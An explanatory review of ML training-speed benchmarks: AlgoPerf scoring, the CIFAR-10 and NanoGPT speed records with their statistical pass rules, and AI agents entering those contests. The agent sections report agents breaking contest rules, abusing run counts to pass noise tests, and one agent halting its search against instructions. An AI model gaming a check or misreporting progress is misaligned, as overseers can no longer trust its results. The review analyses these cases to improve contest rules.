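Distributed Shampoo, from a team at Meta, adjusts the weights of a layer jointly, while Adam scales the update to each weight separately. No entry reached every target, but Distributed Shampoo won because it was reasonably fast on almost all of the eight workloads. It was the fastest entry on only two of them, and on translation it took more than twice as long as the fastest.

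Schedule-Free AdamW replaces the falling learning rate with a running average of the weights, so the user doesn't have to decide in advance how long to train. A version with one fixed setting won the self-tuning contest, beating the baseline by 8 percent when no other entry beat it at all. It also took 10 percent less time than the external-tuning baseline on the seven workloads that both completed, although that baseline could try five settings per study.

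Distributed Shampoo won the external-tuning contest, and its lead over Schedule-Free AdamW, in second place, came mostly from the molecule workload. Schedule-Free AdamW took about 2.4 times as long on that workload as the fastest entry, CASPR Adaptive, a time that would have earned partial credit. But on the held-out variant it took about five times as long as CASPR Adaptive to reach the target, so it lost the credit for the original workload too. The published times imply that it would otherwise have scored about 0.77, almost level with Distributed Shampoo. If the molecule workload is left out altogether, Schedule-Free AdamW comes first, by 0.81 to 0.77. Distributed Shampoo stayed first when Kasimbeg and colleagues removed any other single workload.

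Held-out variants voided seven original times in the external-tuning contest, five of them on the molecule workload. Ignoring the variants would have changed the ranking only by swapping CASPR Adaptive with its neighbour. Kasimbeg and colleagues concluded that the variants were probably not worth running and proposed replacing all six with one or two new workloads. The small effect on the ranking is weak evidence that the variants were useless, because entrants knew about them and may therefore have avoided brittle entries.

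### Near misses on ResNet

Only Generalized Adam reached the ResNet-50 target reliably, and it used 97 percent of the time budget. Its settings included plain momentum as well as Adam-type updates, so it could use the kind of optimiser that had set the target. That may explain its success, although the published summary does not show which setting produced its times.

Distributed Shampoo, NadamP and the baseline each reached the target in at least one study but fell just short in the rest, so their median times were infinite. Two more entries came close in all five studies. Several of these would have met a slightly easier target. On the held-out ResNet variant, where the target error was 23.47 percent instead of 22.57, four entries and the baseline got a finite time.

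Kasimbeg and colleagues take these results as support for the median, because it stops an entry from earning a score through one lucky study. Under a first-crossing rule with a single run, any of the three unreliable entries could have received a ResNet time. But an entry that narrowly misses the target still gets the same result as one that crashes.

### What happens if a miss counts as the time budget

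Calculating the average speed-ups in the table requires a finite time for every workload. When an entry missed a target, Kasimbeg and colleagues used the full time budget as its time, as if it had reached the target just after the cut-off. They then divided each entry's time on each workload by the baseline's and took the geometric mean of the eight ratios.

CASPR Adaptive comes third by this measure, with 24 percent, but ranks eighth on the leaderboard, below the baseline, with finite scores on only four of the eight workloads. It stopped with an error on the advert workload and missed the targets on ResNet and one of the speech workloads. It reached the translation target, but that time didn't count towards its leaderboard score because it crashed on the variant. The speed-up calculation ignores the variants.

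CASPR Adaptive's misses barely lower its average speed-up. The baseline used 94 percent of the budget on the advert workload, so an entry that crashed there counts as only 6 percent slower. On the molecule workload, CASPR Adaptive was 3.5 times as fast as the baseline. One very fast time easily outweighs several failures if each failure counts as only a few percent slower. Counting every miss as twice the budget, as the SAT Competition does, would cut CASPR Adaptive's average speed-up to about 10 percent and put it fifth. Distributed Shampoo's 28 percent would not change, because its only miss was on ResNet, which the baseline also missed.

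The 28 percent figure is therefore fairly reliable for these workloads, though it depends on the assumption that both would have needed the same time on ResNet.

### The 2026 results

In September 2026, Kasimbeg and colleagues published results for 13 self-tuning entries on an updated version of AlgoPerf. The new version uses four A100 GPUs, does not score held-out workload variants, and adds a ninth workload, a language model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The self-tuning budget is now 1.5 times the external one, down from three times. The organisers also appear to have cut the number of studies from five to three, as the 2025 paper had recommended. For an entry that succeeds in 80 percent of its studies, this lowers the chance of a finite median from 94 to 90 percent.

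The PyTorch version of an updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first, with a score of 0.57. It reached six targets, five of them within 1.25 times the fastest time. The version written in JAX, another machine-learning library, reached five targets and came fifth. The JAX version is named as the winner in one sentence of the paper, but the tables show that the PyTorch version won, and its results match the paper's description of the winner.

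The second-place entry was nominally AdEMAMix, an optimiser that combines a short memory of past updates with a long one. Its long memory was set to phase in over 500,000 steps, but the workloads last only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so it hardly took effect. Kasimbeg and colleagues describe the entry as effectively a well-tuned AdamW. Another AdEMAMix entry, which did use the long memory, came twelfth.

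None of the 13 entries reached the ResNet target. Across all nine workloads, only 56 of the 117 combinations of entry and workload produced a finite time. The ranking therefore depends at least as much on which targets an entry reached as on how fast it reached them.

Which targets an entry reached depended strongly on its software library. Only JAX entries reached the target for the second image classifier, a Vision Transformer, and only PyTorch entries reached the two speech targets. PyTorch entries took 2.4 to 2.8 times as long per training step as a JAX baseline on ResNet, but less than a third as long on both speech workloads. Different batch sizes explain part of this gap on one speech workload. Kasimbeg and colleagues are still investigating why JAX entries do better on the image workloads. Until they know, differences between a JAX entry and a PyTorch entry can't be attributed to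 the algorithms alone.

The ban on tuning for each workload also affects the ranking. Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 settings of several optimisers on every workload and scored each by the time budget divided by the time to the target, so a score of 1 means reaching the target just as the time runs out. Muon, which came out of the NanoGPT speed records, averaged 1.97 with the best setting for each workload, against 1.51 for NadamW, but only 0.93 with one setting for all nine workloads, against 0.99 for NadamW. Somebody who has the resources to tune for a single task might reasonably prefer Muon, even though it does worse under the self-tuning rules.

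### Relaxing the targets

To see how much near misses affected the ranking, Kasimbeg and colleagues rescored the entries with easier targets. They multiplied each target by $1 + r$ if lower values are better and by $1 - r$ if higher values are better.

| Entry | Rank with original targets | Rank with targets relaxed by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule-Free AdamW v2 (PyTorch) | 1 | 3 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW v2 (JAX) | 5 | 1 |
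| Muon (PyTorch) | 6 | 4 |
| AdEMAMix, with the long memory in use | 12 | 2 |

With a relaxation of 12 percent, Muon (PyTorch) moves into first place, so a different entry comes first at each of 0, 10 and 12 percent. The scores change more smoothly than the ranks because several entries have similar scores.

Relaxing every target by the same percentage is more lenient on some workloads than on others. The table below shows the share of the time budget that the NadamW baseline took to reach the original and the relaxed targets. It leaves out workloads on which the baseline missed the original target.

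| Workload | Original target | Relaxed by 10% | Share of original time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo (advert clicks) | 0.61 | 0.03 | 5% |
| fastMRI (MRI scans) | 0.39 | 0.07 | 18% |
| WMT (translation) | 0.62 | 0.11 | 18% |
| OGBG (molecules) | 0.24 | 0.13 | 54% |
| FineWeb-Edu (language model) | 0.43 | 0.32 | about 75% |

On Criteo, the loss drops to within 10 percent of the target almost immediately, and nearly all the remaining training goes into a small improvement. Twelve of the 13 entries reach the relaxed target in 3 percent of the budget, so the workload hardly distinguishes between them. On FineWeb-Edu, the baseline still needs three-quarters of the training to reach the relaxed target.

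Part of the difference comes from the choice of unit. The FineWeb-Edu target is a perplexity of 22.3, and perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. Raising the target by 10 percent gives 24.5, which raises the loss by only 3 percent, from 3.10 to 3.20. If the organisers had stated the target as a loss, as they do for Criteo, a 10 percent relaxation would have allowed a perplexity of about 30. For ResNet, reducing the accuracy target by 10 percent lowers it from 77.4 to 69.7 percent, while increasing the error target by 10 percent lowers the required accuracy only to 75.2 percent. The description of the method mentions accuracy, but the list of targets gives error rates.

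These relaxations are also much larger than the near misses that motivate them. An entry that reaches 70 percent accuracy on ResNet is well short of the 77.4 percent target. The test shows that the ranking is sensitive to the targets, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if the organisers excused only the smallest misses.

### A hard cut-off or credit for near misses

A hard cut-off, like any stated target, lets outsiders check whether an entry met it. CASPR Adaptive's third place in the speed-up table shows how badly a casually chosen alternative can work out. Waiting for the results before deciding how lenient to be is worse, because whoever decides may also be choosing the winner.

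A cut-off discards a lot of information. In the 2026 results, it treats 61 combinations of entry and workload as identical failures, although some came much closer to the target than others. The targets are also less exact than they look, because each is the median of 20 noisy runs and different seeds would have given a slightly different number. A user who can accept 22.7 percent error instead of 22.57 would want to know which entry reaches 22.7 first, and the leaderboard does not show that.

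Kasimbeg and colleagues use a compromise in their tuning experiments. When a run misses the target, they fit a curve to its progress,

$$y(t) = y_\infty \pm A\,t^{-\gamma},$$

and estimate when it would have reached the target. The run gets credit if the estimate is within twice the time budget, and none otherwise. This separates near misses from hopeless runs, but the estimates are doubtful. The learning rate in these runs falls to zero at the end of the planned number of steps, so a run that has completed its schedule would learn nothing more with extra time. To reach the target, somebody would have to start again with a longer schedule, and the fitted curve does not describe that run.

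The hard cut-off seems the better choice for an official ranking, if the organisers also publish the best score of every run that missed the target. Relaxed targets are useful as a second check if each target is relaxed by a comparable amount. For example, the organisers could relax each target to the level the baseline reaches in 90 percent of its usual time, or relax it by a fixed multiple of the variation between seeds. Either rule would treat Criteo and FineWeb-Edu more equally than a flat 10 percent relaxation, and the organisers could announce it before anyone submits.

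## Public speed records on CIFAR-10 and NanoGPT, 2024 to 2026

AlgoPerf needs a jury, fixed networks and thousands of runs because it tries to isolate the training algorithm. Two public speed contests use none of these. Anyone may post a faster recipe, and almost any change to the network, the optimiser or the software is allowed if the recipe still reaches the target on the same kind of hardware. One contest continues DAWNBench's task of reaching 94 percent on CIFAR-10, now on a single A100 processor. The other, the NanoGPT speedrun, trains a small language model on eight H100s.

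### The CIFAR-10 record after DAWNBench

Jordan set two main conditions for his 2024 record. The clock runs from the program's first access to the training data until it produces its test predictions, and the mean accuracy over repeated runs must be at least 94 percent. The program may warm up the processor on dummy data first. The best earlier recipe, from 2023, took 6.3 seconds. Jordan started from a slower baseline, added one change at a time, and after each one measured the least training needed to reach 94 percent.

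| Change | Epochs to 94% | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45 | 18.3 |
| David Page's frozen first layer | 21 | 8.0 |
| Later layers start by copying their input | 18 | 6.8 |
| Page's higher learning rate for biases | 13.5 | 5.1 |
| Lookahead, which pulls the weights towards a slower-moving copy | 12.0 | 4.6 |
| Six views of each test image instead of two | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Alternating flips | 9.9 | 3.83 |
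| Compiling the program | 9.9 | 3.29 |

Alternating flips were Jordan's own idea. Image recipes usually mirror each training picture with a probability of one half, so half of the pictures appear in the same orientation in two consecutive epochs. Jordan instead mirrored each picture in every second epoch, so the network sees both forms in any two epochs. This raised the mean accuracy from 93.92 to 94.01 percent, a gain of nine test images out of 10,000. Compiling takes up to several minutes before the clock starts, so it only helps people who plan many runs.

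Short runs also make small effects cheaper to detect. Jordan calculates that a gain of 0.02 points needs about 133 runs to confirm at the 5 percent level, if runs have a standard deviation of 0.14 points. The figure follows from

$$N = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.14}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 133.$$

That takes about 11 hours with a standard five-minute recipe and 7 minutes with Jordan's. The formula assumes the baseline's accuracy is known exactly and gives only an even chance of detecting the gain, so a careful comparison needs more runs.

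The record has since fallen below two seconds. Jordan's *CIFAR-10 Airbench* lists a 2.59-second version that uses the Muon optimiser, and the company Hiverge then reached 1.98 seconds. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* (2026), the research group Fulcrum reports an average of 1.828 seconds over 200 runs of a recipe that an AI agent wrote.

Fulcrum's scoring program ran each candidate only 4 to 16 times, and Jordan's recipe did not always pass. The recipe's mean accuracy is 94.01 percent with a standard deviation of 0.14 points, so its average would fall below 94 percent about 44 percent of the time over four runs and 39 percent of the time over 16. Fulcrum lengthened the training schedule so that its agents would start from a recipe that passed.

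### NanoGPT from 45 minutes to under 80 seconds

The NanoGPT contest began with a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that reproduced GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights that OpenAI released in 2019. Karpathy's program took 45 minutes on eight H100s to reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, and that loss became the target. At that loss, the network's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among $e^{3.28} \approx 27$ equally likely tokens.

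*Modded-NanoGPT* has three rules. Entrants may not change the stream of training or validation tokens, must reach a mean validation loss of at most 3.28, and may not use extra compiler settings. The first rule excluded a 2.77-minute run in January 2025, when the official record was about three minutes. That run split the text into tokens differently, which nearly halved the vocabulary and saved computation.

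Within two weeks, the organisers banned a popular compiler setting that saved about 3 seconds of training but added some 25 minutes of untimed compilation. They also started timing ten warm-up steps that had not counted before. Together, these changes raised the standing record from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes.

METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors from May 2024 to March 2026. The time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43, a factor of 31. Some of the steps were:

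| Record | Date | Time | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2024 | 45 min | Karpathy's program |
| 3 | October 2024 | 24.9 min | Muon |
| 5 | October 2024 | 15.2 min | Newer network components and starting weights |
| 12 | November 2024 | 5.03 min | A new attention library and much longer text sequences |
| 20 | January 2025 | 2.99 min | A mix of short and long attention ranges, among others |
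| 41 | October 2025 | 2.35 min | A variant of Muon |
| 62 | January 2026 | 1.66 min | A lookup table for pairs of tokens |

METR also classified where each idea came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adaptations of existing work made it a further 3.0 times as fast, and new inventions a further 1.6 times. Muon was the only invention in the first 20 records, but a third of the later records came from inventions. These labels are one person's judgements, made with help from an AI assistant. METR attributes four of the 77 records to AI agents working with people.

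In May 2026, three students at Yale brought the time down to 81.2 seconds. The fastest time since then is 77.5 seconds, down from 79.7. AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser, credits it to an automated research system built by the company Recursive, which announced the result in June in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026). Recursive measured the time itself, and such measurements need care because supposedly identical hardware varies. For example, the record that the students set out to beat was about 81.8 seconds, but the same code took 85.9 seconds on eight H100s that they rented.

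Contributors account for differences between machines by timing the old and new recipes on the same one. In *New Record*, the post for record 62, ClassicLarry (2026) measured 98.4 seconds for the new recipe and 104.1 for the old one. The old record's official time was 104.9 seconds, so the new record's official time became 99.3, which preserves the measured gain of about 5.6 seconds.

### The test that a record must pass

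Because loss varies between runs, contributors must post enough logs to show at p < 0.01 that the mean is at or below 3.28. ClassicLarry posted six final losses: 3.2756, 3.2786, 3.2773, 3.2791, 3.2778 and 3.2770. Their mean $\bar{x}$ is 3.2776 and their standard deviation $s$ is 0.0012. The test divides the margin below the target by the standard error of the mean:

$$t = \frac{3.28 - \bar{x}}{s/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.00243}{0.00124/\sqrt{6}} \approx 4.8.$$

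If the true mean were exactly 3.28, six runs would give a value this high about one time in 400 ($p = 0.0025$), so the record passes.

The margin an entry needs depends on how many runs the contributor can make. With six runs, $t$ must exceed 3.365. The table below uses a standard deviation of 0.0014, which djdumpling, one of the Yale students, gives as the usual spread between seeds.

| Runs | Required margin below 3.28 |
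|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0056 |
| 6 | 0.0019 |
| 10 | 0.0012 |
| 20 | 0.0008 |
| 40 | 0.0005 |

According to ClassicLarry, 0.001 of loss was worth about half a second of training in January 2026. Someone who posts 40 runs instead of six could therefore train for about 0.7 seconds less without improving the recipe, which is more than the 0.6 seconds the Yale record gained.

The test applies only to the mean loss, so individual runs can still miss the 3.28 target. If losses follow a bell curve, about 2 or 3 percent of runs of the January recipe would miss it, as would about 10 percent of runs of the Yale recipe. The record that the Yale recipe replaced would miss in about a third of its runs on the students' machine. Its ten runs there averaged 3.2794, which gives a p-value of about 0.12, so it would not have qualified as a record based on those runs.

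The 1 percent error rate also holds only if a contributor fixes the number of runs in advance and tries once, but the rules set no limit on attempts. An entry with a true mean of exactly 3.28 would have an 18 percent chance of passing at least once in 20 sets of runs.

Contributors do not have to run the statistical test if they change only how efficiently the same calculations run. This exemption, which was not in the February 2025 version of *Modded-NanoGPT*, soon let some invalid records through. The contributor who set record 24 ran the test anyway and found that records 23 and 24 averaged a loss of 3.281. Records 22 and 25 probably did too. Jordan, who runs the contest, thought he had caused the problem by changing some constants used to store the last layer in 8-bit numbers while re-timing record 21 with newer software.

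He let all four records stand because undoing his change would probably have made them valid. That seems fair, since the fault came before all four and so did not create the gains between them. But 0.001 of loss is not trivial at this level. ClassicLarry later valued it at half a second, and records 23 and 24 gained only 0.7 and 0.8 seconds.

### Trading lower loss for fewer steps

When a change brings the loss below the target, contributors can train for fewer steps and still meet it. For record 62, ClassicLarry added a table of learned values for pairs of neighbouring tokens. With the table and a small bug fix, the network reached the target in 1,600 steps instead of 1,765.

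The Yale record is a smaller example with fuller measurements. It changes the attention layers, in which each token collects information from earlier tokens and from itself. The network already carries each token's own information forward by another route, so part of what attention adds is redundant. A published method called Exclusive Self-Attention removes that part. The students added a gate, a learned number $\alpha$ that controls how much to remove:

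$$y \leftarrow y - \tanh(\alpha)\,\langle y, \hat{v}\rangle\,\hat{v}.$$

Here $y$ is the output of attention for one token, and $\hat{v}$ is the direction of that token's own contribution. Each $\alpha$ starts at zero, where the gate has no effect, and training then adjusts it. The students had first removed the redundant part completely in three layers, but every run ended just above 3.28. The final version has 36 separate gates across six layers. djdumpling gives these averages over ten runs on eight H200 processors:

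| Recipe | Steps | Mean loss | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous record | 1,440 | 3.27941 | 80.40 s |
| Previous record, shortened | 1,410 | 3.28316 | 78.76 s |
| With the gates, shortened | 1,410 | 3.27865 | 79.85 s |

Cutting 30 steps saved 1.64 seconds but raised the loss by 0.0038, which put it above the target. The gates lowered the loss by 0.0045 but added 1.09 seconds of computation, so about a third of the time saving remained.

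djdumpling gives a p-value of 0.0014 for the improvement in loss over the previous record, but that number matches the test against 3.28. The new record's mean is only 0.0008 below the old one's, about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Better evidence for the gates comes from the two 1,410-step recipes, which differ by about ten standard errors.

Most of the students' other ideas failed, including several that replaced an existing part of the recipe. According to djdumpling, replacements are harder because they must beat components that people have tuned for months, while an addition only has to help. The contest may therefore favour small additions over alternatives that would be as good or better after equal tuning.

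### Reusing one validation set

Every NanoGPT record uses the same validation text, the first 10,485,760 tokens of FineWeb's validation set. Averaging over many seeds evens out the chance variation between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* traced this variation to the particular images in a test set.

Averaging does not help when a whole recipe happens to suit the validation text, because every run uses the same text. The size of the set does help. Suppose that two equally good recipes typically differ by 0.3 in their loss on a single token. If tokens were independent, the difference between their averages would have a standard error of

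$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{10{,}485{,}760}} \approx 0.0001.$$

The luckiest of 1,000 equally good variants would then look about 0.0003 better than it was, worth less than 0.2 seconds. The 0.3 is a guess, and the true error is probably larger because tokens in the same document are related. Small errors could also build up over more than 80 records. CIFAR-10 offers less protection because its test set has only 10,000 images and competitors have tuned recipes on it since 2017.

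ClassicLarry ran two extra checks because the loss had been falling so quickly. When random numbers replaced the input text, the loss stayed at about 10.8, the value for guessing at random among some 50,000 tokens, so the network did not have access to the tokens it was predicting. On 1,000 questions from HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, accuracy rose from 22 percent before training to 32.5 percent after it. Neither check measures whether the training recipe is overfitted to the validation text. Scoring the models from old and new records on ten million fresh tokens would measure that with little compute, but the rules do not require it.

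Measured loss also depends on how much context the network is given during validation. The contest allows any sequence length, provided that the outputs are valid probabilities. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025), by a contributor who made most of those improvements, describes extending the attention range of the longest-range layers from 1,408 tokens at the end of training to 2,560 during validation. The extra context lowers the loss without any more training, much as averaging over mirrored images raised accuracy on CIFAR-10. Anyone who uses the network can do the same, though each prediction then takes more computation. But part of the progress since 2024 comes from how contestants evaluate the network, and it is impossible to tell how much from the record times alone.

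### Muon and the question of transfer

Muon is the contests' best-known product. Jordan and his collaborators worked out many of its details on CIFAR-10, then used it to cut the NanoGPT record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Most of a network's weights form matrices, and an ordinary update to a matrix is often strong in a few directions and weak in the rest. Muon makes the strengths roughly equal. It first scales the update down, then applies a short calculation five times, which changes each strength $s$ as follows:

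$$s \leftarrow 3.4445\,s - 4.7750\,s^3 + 2.0315\,s^5.$$

Over five rounds, the formula changes a strength of 0.1 to 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. A strength of 0.5 ends at 0.77, so a fivefold difference almost disappears. The values never settle at exactly 1, but Jordan found that this hardly matters and that five rough rounds are fast. On NanoGPT, Muon needed about a third less data than Adam and added less than 2 percent to the running time.

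METR reports that the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two far larger language models, adopted Muon. This is good evidence that Muon is useful beyond the contest, but it doesn't show how much training Muon saved or whether another optimiser would have saved more. Kasimbeg and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison by Wen and colleagues, who found that Muon leads on short runs but the optimisers SOAP and Kron overtake it on longer ones. That result is compatible with Muon's adoption for larger models, because Muon can beat Adam on a long run and still lose to SOAP.

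The short runs also limit which methods can win. djdumpling's team tried several optimisers that keep a long memory of past updates, including AdEMAMix, and attributed their failure to the run being too short, at about 1,500 steps, for that memory to fill. Such methods might do well in a training run of 100,000 steps. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a separate NanoGPT contest that counts steps instead of seconds and lets entrants change little besides the optimiser. These rules separate the effect of the optimiser from that of changes to the network, but the record run is still only 2,930 steps long.

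Evidence on the other techniques is mixed but mostly encouraging. Jordan scaled the October 2024 recipe up to 1.5 billion weights and matched the HellaSwag score of the GPT-2 model of that size for \$233, compared with \$576 for Karpathy's program. Jordan concedes that some tricks probably won't work at larger scales, especially those that impose extra structure on the network. Karpathy wrote in January 2026 that many recent improvements to nanochat, his program for training small chatbots, came from the NanoGPT contest (note reproduced in Willison, 2026). With these improvements, he beat the original GPT-2's score on a set of 22 evaluations in about three hours, for \$73. Those evaluations are separate from the contest's validation text, so the improvements cannot all come from tuning to that text.

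## AI agents competing for speed under a quality target, 2025 to 2026

By mid-2026, AI agents had written the fastest reported recipes in both public speed contests, with Fulcrum's recipe leading on CIFAR-10 and Recursive's on NanoGPT. A year earlier, agents had trouble reproducing records that people had already set and explained. Agents can try thousands of recipes against the same target, so rules that worked for a few dozen human contributors must handle many more attempts.

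### From copying records to setting them

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, built 19 tasks from consecutive NanoGPT records. The agent received the training script of one record and had to match the speed of the next. It could work without help or with hints in the form of pseudocode, a plain description of the change or a short mock paper. If the old record takes time $t_i$, the next one $t_{i+1}$ and the agent's script $t'_{i+1}$, the score is the fraction of the human speed-up that the agent recovered:

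$$\text{FSR}_i = \frac{t_i - t'_{i+1}}{t_i - t_{i+1}}.$$

If people cut a 10-minute record to 8 minutes and an agent cuts it to 9.5, the agent scores 0.25. The benchmark averages these fractions, so each record counts equally however much time it saved. A half-second timing error hardly affects the score for a record that saved ten minutes, but it changes the score by 0.5 for one that saved a second.

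The agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, inside search programs that proposed changes, tested them and built on the best. The agents struggled to match the human records even with detailed hints. Those models are now several generations old.

The first agent entries appeared in the official NanoGPT history a few months later. METR lists four up to March 2026, from systems called Hiverge, Locus, Aster and Station. Two improved low-level code, and Hiverge's changed how the processors share work. Station adjusted the learning rate and the text lengths, and also discovered that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings for months.

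METR rated all four ideas as shallow or moderate, but a random sample of recent human records would get much the same ratings. The four records show that agents can contribute. However, a person shared the credit for each one, and nobody has published how much that person directed the agent, how many attempts failed first or how much computing the search used.

To measure the cost, METR (2026) ran six agents itself, starting from the 78th record and giving each up to \$10,000 for model calls and processors. The largest gains were about 1.5 percent from Claude Opus 4.8 and about 1 percent from GPT-5.5. METR estimated from interviews that people spend about 16 hours, or \$2,500 of labour, on each 1 percent. It then calculated that Opus 4.8 and a person would achieve the same gain on a budget of \$3,300. This figure is very sensitive to the labour estimate, dropping to \$120 if each 1 percent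 costs \$1,000 of labour and rising to \$14,400 if it costs \$10,000.

### The optimiser-only contest

In May 2026, Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, described two weeks of experiments on the optimiser-only NanoGPT contest, which counts training steps instead of seconds. Entrants may change only the optimiser, the starting weights and related settings.

The two agents were Codex, running GPT-5.5, and Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7. Together they made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours of H200 processor time.

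| Stage | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| First session, before sharing notes | 3,296 steps | 3,100 steps |
| First session, after sharing notes | 3,205 | not listed |
| Second session | 3,037 | 3,040 |
| Third session | 2,950 | 2,930 |

Claude Code's record was 2 percent shorter than the best human result at the time, which was 2,990 steps. The agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods. In a separate session, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline. Before the third session, people had beaten both agents' best results. The agents' final recipes used optimisers that people had recently published, such as Contra-Muon. Claude Code found Contra-Muon only because its operators had restarted it, which made it download the latest public entries.

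The operators intervened about 100 times. Most interventions only checked on progress, but some corrected an agent that had broken the contest's rules or spent too long on one method. The record is therefore evidence about supervised agents. It is unknown how many rule-breaking recipes would have become claimed records without that supervision.

Prime Intellect's summary of the recipes marks two components as "borderline": a set of coefficients for Muon's calculation and the averaging of weights near the end of training. The summary doesn't define the term, so it could refer to the rules or to gains too small to distinguish from noise. Gains that small were a problem. The agents tended to add components and rarely tried removing any. When the operators had them remove one component at a time and retrain, Claude Code's final recipe improved by about 20 steps, because some components had been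 making it worse. These removal tests made up only about 5 percent of all runs.

Late in its first session, Claude Code decided against rerunning a recipe with new seeds, one way of passing by luck, and called it a "lottery" in its log. It then declared the search finished and waited two and a half hours for an instruction, although it had been told to continue without asking.

In the third session, both agents also set learning-rate schedules that extended past the point where the run was scored. One schedule lasted 3,050 steps, but the network reached the target at about step 2,920, before the learning rate had finished falling. This is legitimate, because it is equivalent to using a schedule that ends at a small positive learning rate. The last 130 steps did not count toward the score, but somebody who wanted the best network from that recipe would run them.

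### The noise rule and the logged margins

The contest guards against lucky seeds with a fixed margin that shrinks as the number of runs grows. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a larger experiment from August 2026, requires the mean of eight runs to beat 3.27859. This matches the rule

$$(3.28 - \bar{x})\sqrt{n} \ge 0.004,$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean loss over $n$ runs, since $3.28 - 0.004/\sqrt{8} = 3.27859$. Prime Intellect puts the chance of passing by luck at about one in a thousand, which implies a standard deviation of 0.0013 between seeds.

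The same rule explains the margins the agents logged in May. A 2,950-step recipe from Claude Code had a margin of +0.00439 over 31 runs, and a 2,949-step recipe from Codex had +0.00446 over eight. If these margins are values of the rule's left-hand side, both recipes passed, with mean losses of about 3.2792 and 3.2784. Published results from the contest also fit this reading. *Hybrid Momentum Methods for Optimizing Deep Learning Models* (2026) reports a mean loss of 3.27866 over ten public runs of a 3,250-step baseline, which is a margin of 0.0042.

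The main NanoGPT contest estimates the spread of losses from the submitted runs, but this rule uses a constant. A recipe whose losses vary unusually widely therefore has a better chance of passing by luck. If its losses had a standard deviation of 0.002 and its true mean were exactly 3.28, it would pass 2.3 percent of the time instead of 0.1 percent.

Rules also need careful wording when agents will read them. *Leaderboard*, a rules page for a group of agents working on the contest in April 2026, requires a single run to finish below 3.275. For $n$ runs, it gives the condition as $(3.28 - \bar{x})/\sqrt{n} < 0.005$. The inequality points the wrong way and the square root is in the wrong place, so a recipe with a mean loss of 3.30 would satisfy it. A human contributor would probably notice the mistake, because the page also says that the loss must be at most 3.28, but an agent might apply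 the formula as written.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

A test with a 1 percent error rate is strict for a single recipe but becomes lenient when an agent tests many. If an agent tests 1,000 recipes whose true mean losses are all exactly 3.28, about ten will pass by chance, and the probability that at least one passes is more than 99.99 percent. In a real search, many recipes are too far from the target to pass. However, an agent that removes a few steps after each success keeps returning to recipes close to the target, where lucky passes are most likely.

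The share of false passes depends on how many good recipes the search contains. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 recipes really beat the target by 0.001, the standard deviation is 0.0013, and each recipe gets eight runs. The test would pass about 9 of the 20 good recipes and about 10 of the other 980, so more than half of the passes would be false.

Rerunning the winners on fresh seeds removes most of the false ones. If each of the 19 or so winners gets 30 new runs and is again tested at the 1 percent level, about 8.5 good recipes and 0.1 false ones would remain. The extra runs add only 7 percent to the 8,000 runs of the first search. The confirmation must use only the new runs, because the old results include the luck that helped the recipe get selected.

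In METR's experiment, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make steady progress, but when METR reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times, their final recipes were no faster than the starting point. The agents had been told to confirm promising recipes with eight runs. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly by adjusting a few settings, and the reruns confirmed its gain of about 1 percent.

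Organisers also need to fix the number of runs in advance. If an agent tests a recipe after eight runs, adds eight more when it fails, and tests all sixteen together, the chance of a false pass rises from a nominal 1 percent to about 1.7 percent. With up to ten such tests, the last on 80 runs, it is about 4 percent. This casts some doubt on Claude Code's 31-run result from May. More runs give better evidence if the number was chosen beforehand, but 31 is an unusual choice, and the result's mean of 3.2792 would not have met the limit for eight runs. Prime Intellect reports that models in its earlier experiments had abused the number of samples to pass the test.

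The August rules require eight training runs with eight fixed seeds, so an agent can no longer retry with new seeds or add runs until the average passes. Rerunning the same recipe with the same seed still changes the loss slightly, because the processors do not repeat their calculations exactly. Prime Intellect deliberately did not mention this, but agents discovered it in 42 of about 100 runs. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent can compare two recipes more precisely by running both with the same seed. Several models redesigned their early tests to take advantage of this.

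If a benchmark uses fixed seeds, an agent that tests hundreds of recipes on the same eight seeds may settle on one that suits them, and a later recipe may inherit the advantage. Running the agent's final recipe on eight secret seeds, drawn after the agent has chosen it, would reveal this with eight runs.

*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) separates search from testing in this way. Its agents develop an optimiser for the same contest, and the final version then runs on two held-out seeds. Using held-out seeds removes the selection effect, but two runs are a small sample. Each run stops the first time its loss reaches 3.28, so the reported number is the average step at which this happens. That average is not comparable with a step count at which the mean loss of eight runs beats a stricter limit.

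### Eighteen models on the same contest

The August experiment covered 153 runs by agents based on 18 models. Each agent had eight H200 processors and no internet access, so it could not read the public records. Each agent started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps under Prime Intellect's rules. The human record used for comparison was 2,600 steps, which the contest's maintainers had not yet accepted. The table gives some of the results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

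| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Days used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 |
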